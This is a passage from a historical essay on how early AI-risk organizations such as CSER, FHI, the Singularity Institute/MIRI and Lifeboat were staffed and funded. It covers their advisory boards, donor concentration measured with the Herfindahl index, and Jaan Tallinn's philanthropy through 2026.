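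The application passed two rounds and failed in the last. Commenting on the LessWrong copy of the same post, Ó hÉigeartaigh explained that they had asked for a lot of money for something that was "not a 'traditional' academic discipline". A bid to a British research council that autumn also failed, although the reviewers had ranked it highly too.

Meanwhile Ó hÉigeartaigh had become CSER's acting manager while remaining FHI's manager, and he signed the LessWrong post with both titles. Jaan Tallinn's seed money paid FHI for part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time, and FHI planned to use the payment to hire part-time help. MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, advised CSER and offered it some of MIRI's volunteers, though it is unclear whether any of them did any work for CSER.

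*A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead, 2014) records that Ó hÉigeartaigh was about halfway through increasing his time at CSER from 30% to 80%, which would leave one day a week for FHI. An additional £24,000 paid for the change and let him move to Cambridge. CSER still had no research programme, and its three founders all had full-time jobs elsewhere. Beckstead, a philosopher who worked at FHI, warned that he might have been inclined to ask both institutes easy questions.

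Ó hÉigeartaigh's CV lists him as CSER's executive director from October 2014, but he kept his FHI post until April 2015. The University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk*, a submission to the national assessment of British research, also dates his employment at Cambridge from that April. He therefore appears to have been on Oxford's payroll for about his first six months as CSER's executive director.

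He brought experience of running an unusual institute inside an old university. At FHI he had organized a large conference on general AI in December 2012 and helped to set up a research partnership with the insurer Amlin, which Sandberg believes was the first industry collaboration in the history of Oxford's philosophy department. He had also tried to handle management and meetings with funders himself so that Bostrom could do research. He did similar work at CSER, where he wrote grant applications, ran publicity and dealt with Cambridge's bureaucracy. In September 2014 he organized a workshop that brought CSER's advisers together with German policymakers.

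FHI did not already have all of this knowledge. Ó hÉigeartaigh dates his start in fundraising to January 2013, the month of the joint European bid, so he learned much of what he knew about it while working on CSER's behalf. By the time he wrote the CV, he held a share in four grants, including £1.8 million for research on managing extreme technological risks and £1 million for an AI policy centre run jointly with Oxford. The exchange between the institutes clearly continued after he left.

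CSER grew quickly once it had money. Its first postdoctoral researchers arrived in September 2015, according to its *About us* page, and *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016) reports that the number of researchers went from one to eight in the following year. A biography from CRASSH, the Cambridge humanities centre that first hosted CSER, credits Ó hÉigeartaigh with leading CSER "from concept to physical centre". Sandberg, writing from the institute Ó hÉigeartaigh had left, calls him "instrumental" in establishing CSER.

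There is strong evidence that he brought management skills from Oxford to Cambridge, because we know what he did at Oxford, when he started doing it at Cambridge, and who paid for the time in between. It is harder to show that he also brought a research agenda. Price, Rees and Tallinn had chosen existential risk as CSER's subject before he was involved, and Sandberg describes the Oxford and Cambridge institutes as "sibling institutes" that shared a focus but each followed its own path.

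### Famous names

Aubrey de Grey, a biologist who works on defeating ageing, was an advisor to the Singularity Institute. In a talk at its 2006 conference, later carried on IEET's website as *Aubrey talk on Longevity and the Singularity transcribed* (de Grey, 2007), he said the institute had brought him in partly because he had once done AI research, and partly for advice on "how to get good exposure" from someone used to dealing with the media. He had left AI for biology about twenty years earlier and said he didn't feel qualified to judge the institute's forecasts. He wasn't sure the Singularity would be a good thing, but he thought the institute was right to worry about careless AI.

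De Grey's advice on publicity may have been useful, and he kept taking part. At the 2009 conference he joined Yudkowsky and Thiel on a panel that Vassar moderated and that, according to The New Atlantis, had "no particular topic". But he served too many other organizations to give much time to each. *Lifeboat Foundation* (2006), a blog post by a new Lifeboat adviser, places him on Lifeboat's advisory board by April 2006, and SourceWatch's *Foresight Institute* lists him on Foresight's editorial board in July 2013. Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Aubrey de Grey* names at least five more advisory boards, including one for a project on rockfish.

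Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularize the Singularity, did real work for at least one group rather than just lending his name. According to Lifeboat Foundation (2009), he was the third person to join its scientific advisory board, gave it a five-figure sum or more, worked on its programme against biological threats and helped to write its mission statement. The donation alone makes this a working tie, if Lifeboat's account is accurate.

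His other roles are less clear. *Singularity Institute* (2011), a description on a blog, lists him as a director of the institute in April 2011, but a blog is poor evidence for a directorship, and according to other accounts, he left the board in 2010. He was on Foresight's board of advisers by July 2013. The Foresight Institute's announcement, *Kurzweil, Gilmore join Foresight Board of Advisors*, quotes him as saying that Foresight had already been advising him for years.

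Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, joined the network later. In about September 2013, somebody copied CSER's list of advisers to an internet forum under the title *Centre for Study of Existential Risk*. The copy includes Tegmark and Bostrom, which gives an approximate date for Bostrom's seat at CSER. It omits Russell, but it also omits Stephen Hawking, whom Ó hÉigeartaigh had announced as an adviser in August, so it was evidently incomplete. Russell was on the board by the following winter, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014).

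CSER's *Advisory Board additions* said that Russell would advise its research team on the safe development of AI. But CSER's first postdoctoral researchers arrived about 18 months after he is first recorded as an adviser, so until then he had almost nobody to advise. The board seats were also meant to give the centre legitimacy. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead that CSER's second priority, after raising money, was to widen its networks, partly by "adding influential people" to its boards, because it wanted enough academic and political weight to turn research into policy.

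Russell's interest in the subject was real and predated all of his seats. In the late 1990s he ran a workshop on the long-term effects of AI called "The Big Picture", and came away with the impression that most of his colleagues didn't care. In September 2013 he gave the keynote address at a conference that FHI hosted in Oxford. Ó hÉigeartaigh counted Russell's "active involvement" among the results of FHI's efforts to raise awareness. FHI can't have been the source of his original worry, but it may well have given him company and an audience.

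In May 2014 Hawking, Tegmark, Russell and the physicist Frank Wilczek publicly called for more research on the risks of AI. In a notice for Cambridge's philosophy faculty, Moss (2014) introduced the first three as members of CSER's advisory board, so their membership was already helping to associate CSER with their work. Tegmark also co-founded FLI that year, which is much stronger evidence of commitment than an advisory board seat. A MIRI brochure from 2015 or later lists Russell as a research adviser and Tegmark as a general adviser.

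Rees, the most eminent of CSER's founders, took an active part in its work. Ó hÉigeartaigh credits him and Price with approaching advisers, meeting funders and writing applications, and in April 2014 Rees was organizing two workshops for senior scientists and policymakers.

| Person | Posts and seats | Dates | Evidence of work | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Hughes | WTA secretary; IEET co-founder and executive director | After 2001; 2004, and as director by August 2007 | Helped to run both | Bostrom; Emerson |
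| Ben Goertzel | Singularity Institute research director; Lifeboat adviser | 2007–2010; entry undated, but describes him in that post | Led OpenCog | Timelines; Lifeboat Foundation |
| Michael Vassar | Singularity Institute fundraiser, then president; nanotechnology task force; Lifeboat adviser | 2007–2012; the last two probably by early 2009 | Raised money, wrote a proposal for Lifeboat | Timelines; Lifeboat Foundation |
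| Eric Drexler | Foresight co-founder; FHI senior research fellow | 1986; by 2019 | Wrote a technical report for FHI | Drexler |
| Christine Peterson | Foresight executive director; MIRI adviser | 1997; 2013 or later | Ran Foresight | Tech Insider; Foresight Institute |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | FHI manager; CSER acting manager, then executive director | 2011–2015; from 2013 | Managed both day to day | His CV; Beckstead |
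| Ray Kurzweil | Lifeboat adviser and donor; Singularity Institute director; Foresight adviser | By April 2006; listed April 2011; by July 2013 | Money and drafting for Lifeboat; unclear elsewhere | Lifeboat Foundation; *Singularity Institute*; SourceWatch |
| Aubrey de Grey | Singularity Institute adviser; Lifeboat adviser; Foresight editorial adviser | 2006; by April 2006; by July 2013 | Talks and publicity advice for the Singularity Institute | de Grey; *Lifeboat Foundation*; SourceWatch |
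| Max Tegmark | CSER adviser; FLI co-founder; MIRI adviser | About September 2013; 2014; 2015 or later | Co-founded FLI | *Centre for Study of Existential Risk*; MIRI |
| Stuart Russell | CSER adviser; MIRI adviser | By February 2014; 2015 or later | Spoke at FHI's 2013 conference | GiveWell; MIRI |

### Lifeboat's 1,500 advisers

Wilczek also sat on the Lifeboat Foundation's scientific advisory board. A novelist who joined the board in March 2006 wrote happily in *Scientific Advisory Board* (2006) about serving alongside Kurzweil and two Nobel laureates, including Wilczek. Lifeboat clearly deserves no credit for Wilczek's appeal about AI eight years later. The academic from Monash University who joined in April 2006 was just as pleased with the company and felt "humbled by the offer". Famous members evidently made it easier to recruit others.

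On 27 August 2011, Lifeboat Foundation (2011) announced that John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, had become the 1,500th member of its advisory board. Lifeboat had by then divided the board into 38 smaller ones, on subjects from particle physics to space settlement. If any two people on the same board count as connected, a board of five produces 10 connections and a board of 1,500 produces 1,124,250. A map of the field that counted all shared seats equally would therefore mostly show whom Lifeboat had invited to its board.

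Lifeboat replied that most advisory boards are too small to do anything except advise, while its own members had written reports, given money, organized events and joined the staff. This was true of some members, including Kurzweil and Vassar. But Lifeboat didn't say how many, and even if a hundred members had worked hard, we would know only that the other 1,400 had once agreed to join.

The list also doesn't show who is still involved. Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board*, a page on its website, gives Goertzel's old job. Its entry for Peter de Blanc, a young mathematician, refers to work he will be doing "in the near future" and uses the name the Singularity Institute gave up in 2013.

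Long lists also let an organization share the credit for what its members do elsewhere. When Singularity University opened in February 2009 with backing from Google and NASA, Lifeboat announced that the school's head would be "the Lifeboat Foundation's Ray Kurzweil". Kurzweil was the only connection Lifeboat described, but a reader could easily have concluded that the foundation had helped to found the university.

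## How much did each organization depend on a few donors?

Donor concentration, the share of an organization's income that comes from one or a few sources, shows which donors could have crippled the organization by losing interest in it. Among the early groups, the Singularity Institute and FHI provide the most detailed figures. Each depended heavily on a different donor at first.

### The Singularity Institute's first money

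Brian and Sabine Atkins, who founded the institute with Eliezer Yudkowsky, were probably also its first funders, but how much they gave is unclear. They don't appear in MIRI's *Top Contributors*, which lists only people who have given at least $5,000 and want to be recognized. An early version of the institute's website, quoted in Timelines, mentions only "individual donors".

A better clue comes from the institute's tax returns, which Brandon Reinhart, a LessWrong reader deciding whether to donate, examined in *SIAI—An Examination* (2011). He found that from 2002 to 2005 the institute paid Yudkowsky through research grants, not a salary. According to the returns, no public funds went into these grants, because Yudkowsky was also an officer. Presumably somebody close to the institute gave money for the purpose. The Atkinses are the obvious candidates, though Reinhart doesn't name the donor.

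In February 2005 the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, where far more rich people were interested in computers. Its executive director, Tyler Emerson, had a background in fundraising, and within ten months of the move he had secured Peter Thiel as a donor.

### Thiel's share

Thiel's first recorded support was his $100,000 matching challenge, which opened on 20 December 2005. Other donors gave enough to claim the full match, so the drive raised about $200,000, half of it from Thiel. He became an advisor only in the drive's last week, after he had committed the money, so the role looks more like recognition for a donor than a way of recruiting one.

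Reinhart found that donations rose noticeably in 2006 and kept growing, which he attributed to new large donors. In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. According to Reinhart, these three gifts, totaling $323,000, made up most of that year's donations. Calculating their exact share requires the total from the 2007 return. ProPublica's summary of the institute's filings, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, gives income figures only from 2010 onwards, but has earlier returns as downloadable documents.

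Zahra gave the institute almost exactly as much as Thiel did in 2007, so it would be misleading to call Thiel its sole patron that year. MIRI's list credits Cartmell with $146,700 in total, about half of which he gave in 2007. It is unclear whether any of these 2007 gifts were part of the $200,000 challenge grant that Michael Vassar raised the same summer.

The best-known estimate of Thiel's share comes from February 2011, when Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell interviewed some of the institute's staff. According to his notes, they said they had brought in $500,000 to $700,000 over the past year, including $250,000 from Thiel, which puts his share between 36% and 50%. His contribution was also more than the combined salaries of the four full-time employees they listed, about $226,000.

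The staff were estimating the total, however, and their estimate seems to have been too low. The institute's 2010 tax return, which is better evidence, shows total income of $914,898, including $756,002 in donations. If "the past year" roughly meant 2010, Thiel supplied 27% of the institute's income and 33% of its donations. Both percentages still rely on what the staff told Karnofsky about the amount Thiel gave.

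| Year | Total income | Donations | Programmes, mainly the Summit | Asset sales | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $914,898 | $756,002 | $158,891 | $0 | $439,831 |
| 2011 | $946,356 | $664,211 | $282,134 | $0 | $430,443 |
| 2012 | $1,633,946 | $1,006,055 | $295,086 | $332,324 | $752,290 |
| 2013 | $1,722,383 | $1,329,419 | $1,203 | $365,806 | $1,778,189 |

These figures, all from ProPublica, suggest that the institute could have covered its 2010 costs without Thiel's $250,000. It spent $644,669 that year and would still have taken in about $665,000, leaving about $20,000. But its net assets at the end of the year would have paid for only about eight months of work, and in 2009 it had reported the theft of $118,803, nearly as much as Thiel gave in 2007. By 2010, Thiel's money paid for growth and a margin of safety, while in 2006 and 2007 the institute probably couldn't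 have done much without large donors like him.

MIRI lists the Thiel Foundation's lifetime total as $1,627,000, but doesn't make clear whether this includes Thiel's personal gifts in 2006 and 2007. His support lasted until 2015. Even if the foundation gave the entire total between 2010 and 2015, it provided no more than a quarter of the roughly $6.6 million in donations the institute received in those years. Donations rose from $1.58 million to $2.28 million the year after his support ended, so the institute did not depend on him to maintain its size.

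This was partly because the institute had found more donors, as Reinhart had urged. He had expected it to rely on small gifts from enthusiasts, and wrote that he "must have been out to lunch" when he predicted this. He had never given to the institute before he started reading its returns. MIRI now lists his donations as $50,050.

Some of the newer donors also had more formal power than Thiel. Edwin Evans, who joined Jaan Tallinn in a $125,000 matching challenge in December 2010, was chairman of the institute's board by 2014 and remained a director in 2024. His gifts total $639,196. Thiel gave more than twice as much, but his only known post there was a seat on the advisory board.

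### The Singularity Summit

The institute started its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, in 2006 with help from Thiel and Ray Kurzweil. The first summit took place at Stanford on 13 May, three months after Thiel became an advisor. He was already funding the institute's work by then, so the summit can't have introduced him to it.

The conference may have found other donors. Reinhart argued that it brought together people who might fund the institute, and that reports in *TIME*, the *Guardian* and *Popular Science* made the institute's ideas seem less strange. This is plausible, but he gave no count of attendees who later donated. The evidence for other routes is more direct. The staff told Karnofsky that their fellowship programme, which brought people to work with the institute for a few months, had "almost paid for itself in terms of donations". MIRI later asked nearly everyone who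 had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they had first heard of it. According to Timelines, four of them had heard of it through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction.

The Summit mattered more clearly as a source of income. Emerson was selling tickets for $50 in August 2007, so Reinhart is mistaken in saying it was free until 2008. The 2007 conference cost $101,577. As attendance grew, the institute added sponsors, and the Summit first made a surplus in 2010. By 2011 the institute earned 30% of its income from its programmes, and presumably nearly all of that came from the Summit.

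That percentage overstates the Summit's usefulness, since most of the money went back into running it. The staff told Karnofsky it was only slightly profitable. The Summit paid for its own publicity, but the institute still depended on its donors.

In December 2012 the institute (later MIRI) sold the Summit to Singularity University. Its returns for 2012 and 2013 list asset sales totalling almost $700,000, which probably include the proceeds. Programme income then nearly vanished. By 2015 MIRI had more donors, but it also depended more on donations, which made up more than 95% of its income, compared with 70% in 2011.

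### James Martin and FHI

FHI owed its existence to a single gift, although it received only a small fraction of the money. In 2005 James Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, which Ough calls the largest donation in the university's history at the time. Nick Bostrom had already come across Martin, who also produced a documentary in which Bostrom appeared.

Martin wanted to fund research on the future and had already approached the university, where Bostrom, a philosopher, had a proposal ready. These facts are enough to explain the gift without the second-hand story that Bostrom won him over at dinner.

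Martin did take a personal interest afterwards. Sandberg writes that Martin's role "cannot be overstated" and that he argued for FHI on his visits to Oxford. Martin called the 21st century a "make or break century", a view very close to FHI's own. But from 2006 to 2012 FHI received £1.3 million, including extensions to the first grant, from the Oxford school that bore his name. That was less than 2% of his gift. Although FHI depended on Martin, it was one of his many projects.

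A private donor added £225,000 to the Martin School's second round of funding, the £1.2 million for the programme on future technology. Amlin, an insurer, paid £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016 for joint research on whether many insurers could fail at once because they rely on the same imperfect models. Private individuals gave £760,000 before 2016. Sandberg summarizes FHI's funding from 2005 to 2016 as 60% from the Martin School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors.

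The Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how far a few companies dominate a market, turns these shares into one number. The index is the sum of the squares of the shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Each s is one donor's share of income, as a fraction. The index is 1 for an organization with a single donor and 0.01 for one with 100 donors who each give 1%. Squaring the shares gives large donors extra weight, so a donor who gives 60% adds nine times as much to the index as one who gives 20%.

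For FHI, the Martin School's 60% share adds 0.6² = 0.36 to the index, and Amlin's 20% share adds 0.2² = 0.04. If the private donors were many and small, they add almost nothing, and the index is 0.40. If one person gave the whole private share, the index is 0.44. It is probably close to 0.40, because even the donor who gave £225,000 supplied only about 5% of the total and would add roughly 0.003. An organization with two and a half equal donors would also have an index of 0.40.

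Sandberg's percentages can't be complete, however, because they add up to 100% without the European Union's money for a project on human enhancement from 2006 to 2008, or the $1.8 million that FHI researchers won from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2015. The FLI money was worth about £1.2 million at that year's exchange rate, more than Amlin paid. Including it lowers the Martin School's share to about 47% and the index to between 0.30 and 0.32. The European grant would lower the index a little more. But the calculation pools more than ten years of income. FHI had fewer large sources of money before Amlin began funding it, so its index in some of those years was probably higher.

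By this measure, FHI's funding was more concentrated than the Singularity Institute's. The index can't exceed the largest single share, so if Thiel was the institute's largest source in 2010, at 27% of its income, its index that year was at most 0.27. The staff's lower estimate of total income would allow an index as high as 0.50, but the tax return is more reliable. The result is slightly surprising because the Singularity Institute has the stronger reputation for depending on one rich donor.

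Thiel could stop giving whenever he liked. Martin's gift, by contrast, went to the school, a university body with its own director, and FHI had to persuade the school that its research was useful for policy. The school renewed its support in 2011 and was still funding FHI when Martin died in 2013, so this money was more secure than funding that depended on one person's enthusiasm.

FHI became much richer after *Superintelligence*, and its funding probably became more concentrated too. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, granted it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant alone was more than three times the total that Sandberg lists from the Martin School, Amlin and private donors. These grants in theory left FHI dependent on one foundation, but it also depended on the Faculty of Philosophy, which controlled its appointments.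 A donor index can't capture that dependence because the faculty wasn't a donor. FHI never spent a large part of the 2018 grant because the faculty had little capacity for hiring and later froze it. Oxford closed the institute even though Open Philanthropy had not withdrawn its support.

### IEET and the WTA

Both organizations are US nonprofits, so any figures for their income should come from the same kind of tax return as the Singularity Institute's. But according to ProPublica, an organization with income below $50,000 now has to file only an electronic postcard confirming that it still exists. Public copies of the longer forms usually omit donors' names. The 2007 gifts to the Singularity Institute are known because its 2009 return detailed large donations from earlier years.

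In 2004, Bostrom raised a $10,000 gift for the WTA. It may have been a large part of the association's budget, or a modest part if many members paid dues. The largest donor's share of funding at the WTA or IEET can't be calculated without annual totals, and it may not have resembled the share at the better-funded institutes.

### Did the organizations share donors?

Until about 2010, the Singularity Institute and FHI seem to have had different main patrons. The Atkinses and Thiel supported the Singularity Institute, and Martin supported FHI. Neither Martin nor Amlin appears on MIRI's donor list, and Sandberg doesn't name Thiel among FHI's funders. This evidence is incomplete because MIRI lists only donors who agree to be named, and Sandberg names none of the private individuals who gave FHI £760,000. A few people may well have supported both organizations, but they can't have been FHI's main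 source of money, because its private donors together gave only about a fifth of its funding.

So the two institutes shared people well before they shared large donors. Whatever brought them together in those years, it wasn't a common paymaster.

The organizations began to share donors when Tallinn, who also provided CSER's seed money, started giving to the Singularity Institute. FLI later gave grants to both Oxford and Berkeley, and MIRI puts FLI's contributions at $412,252. Open Philanthropy, the last and largest shared donor, became FHI's most important funder and tops MIRI's list of named contributors with $15,925,143, almost ten times the Thiel Foundation's total. By 2018, Open Philanthropy could have hurt institutes in both Britain and the United States by cutting its funding, which neither Thiel nor Martin could have done alone.

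MIRI still has very large donors whom the list leaves out. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* names an anonymous investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who gave in 2018 and 2021, first among its largest contributors. MIRI received $25.8 million in donations in 2021 but only about $600,000 in 2024, when it spent $6.5 million. It can spend more than it raises because it saved much of the earlier money. Its net assets at the end of 2024 were $15.2 million, enough for a little over two years of spending at the 2024 rate. The Singularity Institute had less money in 2010, but its income probably varied less from year to year.

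### The funding map in 2026

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, appears to dominate AI safety funding more than Thiel ever dominated the Singularity Institute's. In a funding map published in October 2026, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher of tech culture, attributed about 71% of $2.879 billion, or roughly $2 billion, to Coefficient Giving. That share alone would put the Herfindahl index for the whole sum at 0.50 or more, higher than FHI's in its early years.

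But the total combines grants that funders have already made with projections of future ones. A large projected sum from one donor could raise that donor's share before any of the money is paid. Comparing the 71% with FHI's 60% as if both described past income would therefore be a mistake.

Weiss-Blatt is also a critic of the groups on the map. According to Fortune (2025), she argued in earlier research that a small circle of donors supplied much of the money behind hundreds of groups calling for strict AI regulation or a halt to advanced systems. She named Moskovitz, Tallinn, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. David Sacks, who was then advising President Trump on AI, cited that work when he claimed that public distrust of AI was manufactured, but shared donors don't show that ordinary people's distrust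 is insincere. Weiss-Blatt's stance affects which groups she counts as one movement, and therefore how large and coordinated it looks. It doesn't make the sums wrong, and grants are fairly easy to check.

Including government and investor money would probably make Coefficient Giving look less dominant. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history on LessWrong, government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, as Britain, Canada, Australia and others set up or funded research programmes. Investors have also put about $268 million into safety startups. In 2008 no government was spending much on the dangers of advanced AI, so a small institute that lost its main donor had few other sources of funding. Today a safety organization can apply to a public agency, though it may not want to if it hopes to criticize the government.

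Many individual groups still depend on one donor. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the nonprofit Redwood Research was running on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Stan also argued that the next wave of money depended on AI companies going public, which Anthropic has since done. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. The *AI safety funder bulletin* also lists a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI among the field's funders.

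More donors should mean a lower Herfindahl index, but the index doesn't account for donors whose wealth depends on the same source. Seven founders who own shares in the same company count as seven donors, but a single crash could shrink all their gifts. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen to the field's funding if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily exposed to AI. The early organizations had far less money, but their patrons' fortunes came from different sources: Thiel's from PayPal and investing, Martin's from an earlier generation of computing, and Tallinn's from Skype.

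## What did Jaan Tallinn fund, and how did he choose?

Tallinn was the first large donor shared by two of the early organizations. He studied theoretical physics at the University of Tartu in Estonia and became a founding engineer of Kazaa, a file-sharing program, and then of Skype, according to the World Economic Forum's *Jaan Tallinn*. Skype made him rich, and by about 2010 he was telling audiences that it would probably be the most successful project of his life and that he had to work out what to do next.

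### From Skype to the Singularity Institute

Tallinn came across Yudkowsky's writing on Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias. I. J. Good's argument about machines that improve their own design eventually persuaded him. He looked for a flaw in the argument, much as he would look for a bug in a program, and couldn't find one.

Tallinn remained a sceptic until he and Yudkowsky talked for four hours at a San Francisco airport restaurant in March 2009, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. Afterwards he wrote the Singularity Institute a cheque for $5,000, Mara Hvistendahl reported in the Guardian in 2019. The sum was trivial for him but not for such a small institute.

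Tallinn made his first large commitment in December 2010, when he and Edwin Evans promised to match donations to the institute dollar for dollar, up to a combined $125,000. That maximum equalled about 17% of the institute's donations in 2010, or 19% of those in 2011. How they split the cost is unclear, but Tallinn's part was useful, though smaller than Peter Thiel's support at the time.

### Reading MIRI's donor list

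Before 2014, Tallinn had probably given the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, less than half of the $1,631,447 that MIRI currently credits to him. That figure comes from MIRI's list of top contributors, last updated on 30 April 2026, and covers every year up to 2026. MIRI gave his total as $1,085,447 in November 2021, so the other $546,000 was added to the list later. Hvistendahl put his giving at more than $600,000 by 2019.

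The totals also include what MIRI calls "matching funds leveraged". If someone gives $1,000 during a matching drive and another donor matches it, the list may credit the first donor with $2,000, half of which someone else paid. MIRI doesn't explain how it credits the donor who provides the match, as Tallinn did in 2010, so his total could include dollars that are also counted under other names. The sum of the list is therefore not a reliable measure of MIRI's income.

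In another respect, the figure may be too low. MIRI also lists $3,372,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes mainly Tallinn's money, and $1,101,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity he supported heavily. Together with his own entry, these come to about $6.1 million. Other people also gave through both organizations, so Tallinn supplied at most that much, but his own entry clearly leaves out a lot of his later money.

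### A taxi in Copenhagen

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) began with a chance conversation in the summer of 2011, when Tallinn shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Huw Price, an Australian philosopher about to move from Sydney to a professorship at Cambridge. Tallinn said he thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving artificial intelligence as from heart disease or cancer. Price described the ride in a New York Times essay in January 2013.

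Price had heard arguments about the danger of AI before, but he said he took them seriously only when he heard them from somebody with a reputation for practical work in software. He was also well placed to act, because he would soon have a senior post at a famous university and a fellowship at Trinity College, where the astronomer Martin Rees was Master.

Rees already thought the subject mattered. In his 2003 book *Our Final Century*, he had given civilization about even odds of getting through the century without a severe setback. He had also been president of the Royal Society and sat in the House of Lords, so people who would have ignored a programmer's fears about AI were likely to listen to him. It is unclear which of the other two first proposed a centre to him. Tallinn later spoke with some admiration of how carefully Rees balanced an alarming message against the need to sound reasonable.

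Each founder brought something the other two couldn't easily supply. Price had philosophical contacts and a new job that left him some freedom to start things, Rees had unmatched standing in British science, and Tallinn had money. Hvistendahl reported that Tallinn put in about $200,000 at the start. Part of that money paid for Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's time while he was still on FHI's staff.

Cambridge gave CSER the use of its name, a place within CRASSH, and the right to apply to research councils as a university body, but no research budget. The seed money mattered because the two large bids of 2013 failed, and for that year or so the centre had few other ways to pay anybody. The $200,000 would have supported perhaps two or three researchers for a year, but it paid for a manager who could write grant applications instead. CSER eventually won grants many times larger.

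### Other gifts and posts

Tallinn's giving to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) is harder to date. Hvistendahl reported in 2019 that Tallinn had given FHI more than $310,000, but not when he started. He may be one of the unnamed private donors in Anders Sandberg's history. The earliest firmly dated payment from his money to FHI was for Ó hÉigeartaigh's work in 2013. CSER was buying an FHI employee's time, so this was not really a donation.

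He also supported Seth Baum and Tony Barrett's Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, through grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended. The fund began in 2019, eight years after Baum and Barrett started the institute, so those grants did not help it get started. There is no sign that he gave to the World Transhumanist Association or to IEET. His money went to the organizations in the network concerned with extinction, and he became involved after the transhumanist organizations had done most of their work.

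| Recipient | First gift or investment | Amount | Tallinn's formal post | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute (later MIRI) | 2009 | $5,000 at first; $1,631,447 by April 2026, including matching funds | None established | Hvistendahl; MIRI |
| CSER | 2012 | About $200,000 at the start | Co-founder | Hvistendahl; World Economic Forum |
| FHI | Unknown; by 2019 | More than $310,000 | None established | Hvistendahl |
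| Future of Life Institute | Unknown | Unknown | Co-founder in 2014, later a listed director | World Economic Forum; Future of Life Institute |
| DeepMind (investment) | Between 2010 and 2014 | Unknown | Board member | Semafor |
| Anthropic (investment) | 2021 | Led a $124 million round; his own share of it is unclear | None; he did not take a board seat | Semafor |

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was the second nonprofit Tallinn helped found, two years after CSER. CSER was a research centre inside a university, while FLI organized conferences, made grants and campaigned in public. Tallinn helped with the principles for AI research that came out of FLI's 2017 conference at Asilomar. In 2023, FLI published an open letter asking for a six-month pause, and he later wished the companies he had funded had signed it.

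### Why he backed so many

In 2018 Tallinn described his method as cultivating diversity. When capable people wanted to work on reducing existential risk, he gave them a small amount of money. If they were still there later and doing useful work, he gave more. By then he had supported 10 to 20 organizations and projects this way over about ten years.

Tallinn started in 2009 with one scenario for how AI could go wrong, in which a machine improves itself so quickly that its makers lose control. As more people entered the field, they proposed others, such as AI systems out-planning humans without any sudden leap. He assigned some probability to any argument in which he could find no flaw, so it made sense to fund people working on each possibility. He also saw a risk in waiting to give, because he thought money might lose its meaning once AI reached human level.

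Tallinn also thought his software career had given him what he called a brand, which he could use to support arguments that he believed but that respectable people ignored because of who was making them. Price's essay shows that this worked at least once, on someone who then co-founded a research centre. But his reputation helped mainly with scientists, programmers and investors, who knew what building Skype had involved. Kahn (2020), in *He’s worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, wrote that Tallinn had "arguably done the most" of any technology investor about the threat but was far more obscure than Elon Musk.

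A simpler possible explanation for the same gifts is that Tallinn funded people he met. Yudkowsky's institute introduced him to many AI researchers, including Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. He met Price in a taxi. Around 2017 he began working with Andrew Critch, a former MIRI researcher, at BERI. He proposed Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's former director, for Anthropic's board. A stranger with an equally good idea but no friends in Berkeley, Oxford or Cambridge would have had trouble reaching him.

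Two facts suggest that Tallinn did not choose only by acquaintance. His involvement began when he read Yudkowsky's argument and became interested in it before the two had met, though it took a meeting to convince him. He also knew people at OpenAI well, met them regularly and offered to pay for safety research there, but in the end gave the organization nothing, according to Semafor.

Tallinn most likely found groups through people he knew, then used his own judgement to choose which ones to fund. If so, his portfolio was less diverse than it looked. Organizations whose leaders met through the same institute may disagree about how AI will go wrong but still share the assumption that AI is the main danger, as Tallinn did. In 2018 he ranked engineered diseases close behind AI because they are cheap to make, but he thought human intelligence could at least be used against them.

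### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund values a grant

By 2018 Tallinn wanted to give away much more, but he was already supplying so much of BERI's money that he felt unable to increase his share unless other donors joined him. He and Critch were looking for a way to make his giving more like that of an institution. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which started the next year, grew out of this work.

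Tallinn's funding is large by the standards of the early organizations. In 2020 he pledged to fund grants worth at least 20,000 times the year's lowest price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, in each of five years. The lowest price in 2024 was $2,100, which set that year's minimum at $42 million. By his own published accounts, his donations funded $44 million of grants in 2023 and $51 million in 2024. At the 2024 rate, he funded about as much every twelve days as the Singularity Institute received in total donations in 2013, and about as much every day and a half as CSER received in seed money.

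The fund calls its method the S-process, where the S stands for simulation. Applicants describe their work and how much money they could use. A panel of recommenders reads the applications, and each member draws a curve for every applicant showing how valuable the next dollar would be, given how much the applicant already has. The curve normally slopes downwards, because the first $100,000 may keep a group running while the fifth $100,000 may pay for a nicer office.

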